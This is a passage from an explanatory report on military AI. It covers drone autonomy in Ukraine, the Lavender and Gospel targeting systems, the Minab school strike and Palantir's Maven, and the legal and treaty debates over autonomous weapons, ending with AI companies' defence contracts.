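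It is harder to build software that finds its own targets than software that follows a marked one. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had carried out a few attacks without human oversight, but nobody outside the company confirmed this. A representative of another Ukrainian maker, Aero Center, told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Aero Center and other Ukrainian makers also considered the risk of killing the wrong people too high, so they leave the strike decision to a person, despite their commercial interest in promoting their software. That may change if jamming gets worse, because an operator can't approve a strike once the drone has lost its link.

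### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza turned attention from weapons to the software that proposes targets. In November 2023 and April 2024, Yuval Abraham of the Israeli magazine +972 described two decision-support systems, Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender, which scores people on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Six intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that it was a man. The officers said the army accepted Lavender's output after a sample check found it was right about 90 percent of the time.

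If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have gone through the list in about 206 hours. These figures don't show how many people on the list the army attacked, or how many of those attacked were on it by mistake.

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine each target. Abraham's sources were anonymous, but there were six of them, they spoke about their own work, and the Guardian also published their accounts. They are credible on how their units worked in the first weeks of the war, but less credible on the army as a whole. The 90 percent figure is the weakest part of their account, because nobody has published the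 sample or said how the checkers decided who was a militant.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a US Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The town's prosecutor listed 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian state media gave the highest count, with 168 children and 14 adults.

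The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and satellite images later showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed its data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war, and officers there used the data to set the missile's coordinates. This account comes from a New York Times report of 11 March on the military's preliminary findings. The Oman Observer republished the report as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026).

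An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and written a note, but it went into a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Analysts looked at the building several more times, but nobody corrected the record. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites CNN sources who said that databases had also flagged intelligence on Iranian targets as badly out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway for "expediency".

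The US military used AI in the war on Iran through Palantir's Maven Smart System. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for picking out objects in drone footage. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Maven now combines satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. It can list possible targets, rank them, and suggest which unit should attack with which weapon. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of the system when the war began. Officers still had to approve each strike.

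In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was probably an ordinary human one and was unlikely to have come from new technology. In the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the bombing. These sources said that the base would have been on a target list the military had built over decades, and that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, because comparing old and new satellite images, or searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

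In September, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's investigators had also faulted heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems and compressed timelines, alongside the outdated intelligence and the wrong classification (summarised in Chennamkulath, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Semafor's account, in which the site was an old target that could be found without AI, unless Maven took the site from the old list and raised its priority.

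The accounts are compatible on the main question. People left a false label in a database, Maven could have passed it on faster than anyone checked it, and commanders could have trusted the result because it came from a system that usually worked. That would be automation bias, which Horowitz and Kahn tested with aircraft silhouettes, but with a much more reliable machine and far higher stakes than in their experiment. A slower process might not have spared the school, because the label had already gone uncorrected through several years of unhurried review. Something similar happened in 1999, before Maven, when the CIA used old maps to propose a target in Belgrade. Planners assumed that the agency had checked the site, and the airstrike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people.

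Central Command's response suggests it saw a weakness in the software as well as the database. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it still cannot correct the official database. The Pentagon maintains that Maven does not select targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike.

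The inquiry that could settle much of this does not seem to have been published by early December. Its author, a general from outside Central Command, submitted it in April, and Central Command kept it. Cohen reports that commanders had not ordered the usual in-depth DIA review of the strike by early July, although one official said the inquiry was meant to replace it. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had told staff to hold the inquiry's report until after the elections of 3 November. All accounts of AI's part in the strike therefore rely on anonymous officials, some of whom work for the organisations at fault.

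Critics often point to the pace of the campaign. The White House said US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day.

The rate does not mean that an officer spent four minutes on each target, because many officers work at the same time and they can review a fixed site months before a war. If 100 officers each spent eight hours a day only on reviews, they would have 140 minutes for each target, and ten officers would have 14 minutes. The military has not said how many reviewers it had, how many proposals they rejected or how many targets they had examined before the war. The total also counts targets rather than decisions, and one decision may cover several buildings on the same base. The rate does show how much reviewing there was to do, and if the staff did not grow with the list of targets, they would have had to hurry.

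### Maven before Iran

Maven had been in use for years by then. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, it detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) bases its account of Maven's role on a recent book by the journalist Katrina Manson. If the book and Barakat are both right, the software correctly detected the vehicle, and the mistake was in deciding who was inside.

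Shabibi's investigation, published in November by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, also compared US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, and the share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

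Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher number of deaths per strike. An analyst who looked only at deaths per strike might miss part of Maven's effect, because the programme was supposed to find more targets and speed up attacks.

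The early software was poor. According to Manson's book, the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent. Shabibi cites these figures in the investigation but does not say that they apply to Somalia. By 2024, Maven identified about 60 percent of objects correctly, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times.

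A comparison of strikes and deaths in Somalia before and after Maven cannot separate its effect from those of other changes. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of the country an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule that had required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without Maven. The investigation acknowledges that other factors contributed. Its statement that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm is better supported, but the same missing data would also hide a real reduction. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

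## The legal arguments and the attempts to set rules

International humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought, has no rule specifically about autonomous weapons. Lawyers therefore argue about whether a commander can use one and still obey general rules written with human attackers in mind.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. It protects civilians, and also soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Critics of autonomous weapons accept that software can recognise a tank, but doubt that it can recognise a man about to surrender, or tell a fighter without a uniform from a farmer with a rifle.

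Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. A bridge may have great military value the day before an offensive and almost none a week later, so a machine would need to account for the commander's plans as well as the scene below it. The rule of precaution obliges attackers to do everything feasible to check a target, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Following this rule depends on noticing when something is odd, as Petrov did in 1983, and software is often bad at this.

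These objections are strong against a weapon that hunts people in a town but weak against one that shoots down missiles over open sea. The law does not require the weapon itself to make the judgment, so a commander can make it before launch if he knows who is in the area and the weapon will not stay long. But that judgment can become outdated, since a drone that waits for six hours over an empty road may still be there when a column of refugees arrives. The duration and area of a weapon's search can therefore matter as much as the quality of its software.

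Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, replied to the critics in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots should be compared with real soldiers. He cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. He argued that a robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until a threat is clear.

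Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack proposed by the targeting software before the weapon can fire. The governor first compares the attack with a list of legal prohibitions and blocks it if it violates any of them. It then looks for an order that authorizes attacks on this kind of target. Finally, it estimates the civilian damage from each available weapon and picks the least harmful, or blocks the attack if even that weapon would cause too much damage. In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone found enemy fighters gathered at a cemetery for a funeral, and the governor prevented it from firing.

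The governor can only apply the law to the labels it receives. It would not have spared the school in Minab, which the database labelled a military target. Many of the benefits do not require autonomy, since the same program could veto a human soldier's shots. Arkin wanted a moratorium until autonomous weapons could do better than soldiers, and he had narrow tasks in mind. His argument is a good reason not to assume that machines must always be worse than soldiers, but he tested the idea only in simulation.

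### Who answers for a mistake

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for each wrongful death. Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could make such choices, and they cannot control what it learns later. The commander sent the weapon out but did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that nobody can fairly be blamed and that armies should not use such weapons. He compared them to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are not fully responsible for what they do.

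The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for deploying the weapon. Releasing an unpredictable weapon among people it might kill is reckless, whatever it does next. Sparrow anticipated this reply and argued that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine's choices become more independent. The disagreement is therefore partly about the kind of machine involved. The reply works well for the Harpy, a radar-hunting drone, because an officer who launches one near a civilian airport knows the risk, but it works less well for a system whose makers cannot say what it will do in a new city.

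The reply has a legal weakness too. War crimes generally require intent, or at least knowledge of the risk, and an officer who relied on a well-tested weapon may have had neither. This gap already exists, though. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, no crew member went on trial, and the United States paid compensation years later without admitting liability. States can pay compensation for a machine's mistakes in the same way, although in Sparrow's view a person would still need to be responsible.

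### The campaign for a ban

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic called for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012). States had set a precedent in 1995 by banning blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. The Stop Killer Robots coalition began its campaign in 2013. That year Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked governments to suspend the testing, production and use of lethal autonomous robots while they worked out rules. Heyns accepted that robots might some day obey the law better than people. His deeper objection was that only a person who understands what dying means should decide to kill another person.

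This argument from dignity doesn't depend on the technology, so better software would not refute it. But it proves less than it first seems to, because it is unclear why death from an artillery shell fired at a map reference is more dignified than death from an autonomous weapon. Defenders of the argument can answer that a human decided to fire the shell at that place, but then they need to explain why deciding to launch a Harpy is different.

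AI researchers joined the debate in 2015. In an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, they called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons and predicted that these would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". In 2017 the institute and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise faces and kill students and politicians. The film made the swarm argument famous but left out most of the practical objections to it. In 2018 thousands of researchers and some companies, including Google DeepMind, pledged not to help build lethal autonomous weapons.

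### Control or judgment

Campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control", meaning that people understand an attack well enough, and have enough power over it, to be responsible for it. Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase in 2013. The phrase is popular partly because it is vague, and governments that support it disagree about whether the Harpy drone would meet the requirement.

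The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions that include supervised defences of ships and bases. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. The word "judgment" matters because an officer can exercise judgment before launch and then have no power over the weapon.

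The main forum for these disputes is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, tried to join the two ideas in *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft's specific measures were more useful than that phrase. Under the draft, states should limit what types of target a weapon can attack by itself, how long and over what area it can operate, and how many attacks it can carry out. They should also guard against automation bias and ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission without human involvement, and that either someone can deactivate it in time or it destroys itself. A Harpy with a small search area and a short flight time might meet these limits, while one that searched a province for a day would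 probably fail.

Before the text became final, US and Russian diplomats removed a safeguard for human review of AI-selected targets, according to IBTimes UK's *US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards* (2026). The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

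The report also changed the definition from a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and other technology, in the December draft, to a combination "operating together". In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the new wording is much looser. A missile battery can fire without data from a weather station, so the old wording excluded the station. Under the new wording, a sensor or a data-analysis program might count as part of a weapon merely because it can contribute to an attack, and might then need its own legal review. That could matter for networks built around software such as Maven, if they become able to attack without a person's approval.

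### Large majorities and a veto

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and the majorities have been large. The first resolution passed in committee by 164 votes to 5 (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*). The latest passed on 29 October 2026 by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). In 2024 only Russia, Belarus and North Korea had voted against (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024), so American policy has hardened.

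Support for a treaty is weaker than the votes suggest, because the resolutions are mild and not binding. The 2025 resolution only asked the CCW to finish its draft "with a view to future negotiation", and Stop Killer Robots expressed disappointment at this in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The 2026 resolution went further and asked the CCW to move on to negotiating an instrument, but did not say that the instrument should be binding.

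A better measure is the number of states that want binding rules. In 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and the president of the Red Cross called for such rules by 2026. When the CCW met in Geneva for its review conference on 16 November 2026, 98 states supported them, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters put the number at around 100 in a report that The Jerusalem Post published as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

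Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, described the bargaining over Schialer's text in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Friday the proposed treaty had become a "framework protocol", a term hardly anyone could explain, and that night it changed to an "instrument". At about two in the morning, the text still told states to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an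 instrument", with work continuing to 2028.

Løvold's employer wants a treaty, but the news agencies describe the same outcome. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. The dispute over the word "negotiate" probably mattered less than the hours spent on it suggest, because even with a mandate to negotiate, Russia or the United States could have vetoed the finished treaty in 2028.

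Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, but it still made the mines harder to sell and to defend in public. The ban weakened in 2025, when Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same pressure and would do little to prevent a flash war between them.

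### The case against a treaty

The United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines. They mainly argue that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. An indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a person or a program picks the target, and many states already review new weapons for legality. American officials add that autonomy can make attacks more precise, so a broad ban might lead to more civilian deaths. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

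The strongest of these arguments is the one about verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't check software in the same way, and a state that expects its enemy to cheat has a reason to cheat first. The claim that existing law suffices is weaker. Delegates in Geneva all agree that the law applies, but they disagree about what it requires of an officer who launches a weapon without knowing which vehicle it will hit, and few courts are likely to settle that soon. The states that oppose new rules also benefit from the uncertainty, since they are among those building the weapons.

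China takes a position between the camps. In 2018 it told the CCW that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. It defined these weapons very narrowly. Among other things, they had to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what their makers expected. Few generals would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China little and would leave loitering munitions and coordinated swarms legal. China abstained in the 2024 vote and was not among the opponents in 2026.

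### Smaller agreements

Governments have also tried non-binding commitments. The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The endorsing states promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other governments joined that November left this out. Two years later the United States and Russia opposed a General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution passed in committee by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, a much smaller majority than in the votes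 on autonomous weapons.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have lost support among the large powers. China endorsed the first summit's statement, in The Hague in 2023, but not the second's, in Seoul in 2024. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the statement, and the United States and China did not.

Confidence-building measures are more modest still, since they try to prevent misunderstandings without limiting the weapons themselves. Horowitz and Scharre proposed an incidents agreement for autonomous craft, modelled on the 1972 deal in which the American and Soviet navies agreed how their ships should signal and keep their distance. States could mark their autonomous ships and aircraft, agree how these will behave when they meet, and keep them out of certain areas. This would address the ambiguous encounter,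 which is the first step in the flash-war argument, and would not require access to anyone's code. It would help much less once a war had begun.

Players in a game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, favoured adopting rules of this kind unilaterally. Doing so makes sense when a rule mostly protects the side that adopts it, such as a rule that autonomous ships should keep clear of foreign warships. Unilateral adoption is less convincing for rules that only work if both sides follow them, and players in a game give up nothing real by accepting limits.

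Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a far more aggressive proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to deter one another from racing to build an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. Each state would threaten to sabotage a rival's project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The main objection is that a government would have to act before the danger was visible, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack everyone can see. The government would have to guess how close its rival was, and a wrong guess could start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

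### Companies and their customers

In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. Google responded by letting the contract lapse and promising not to build AI for weapons, but the Pentagon gave the work to other firms, including Palantir.

The AI companies later became more willing to work with the military. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024 and agreed that December to work on drone defence with the weapons maker Anduril. Meta and Anthropic opened their models to American defence agencies in November 2024, and Google withdrew its promise not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

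Anthropic continued to bar the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits. The war on Iran began on 28 February, while Claude was still part of Maven.

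Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures while the case continued. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. The Pentagon argued, much as the United States did in Geneva, that the law already sets the limits and nobody else should add to them. This argument has some force, because voters can remove a government but not a software company's board. But a supplier may know better than its customer how often the product fails, and refusing to sell it for one purpose is an easy way to pass that knowledge on. Such a refusal binds only the company that issues it, though, and the Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic the same night.
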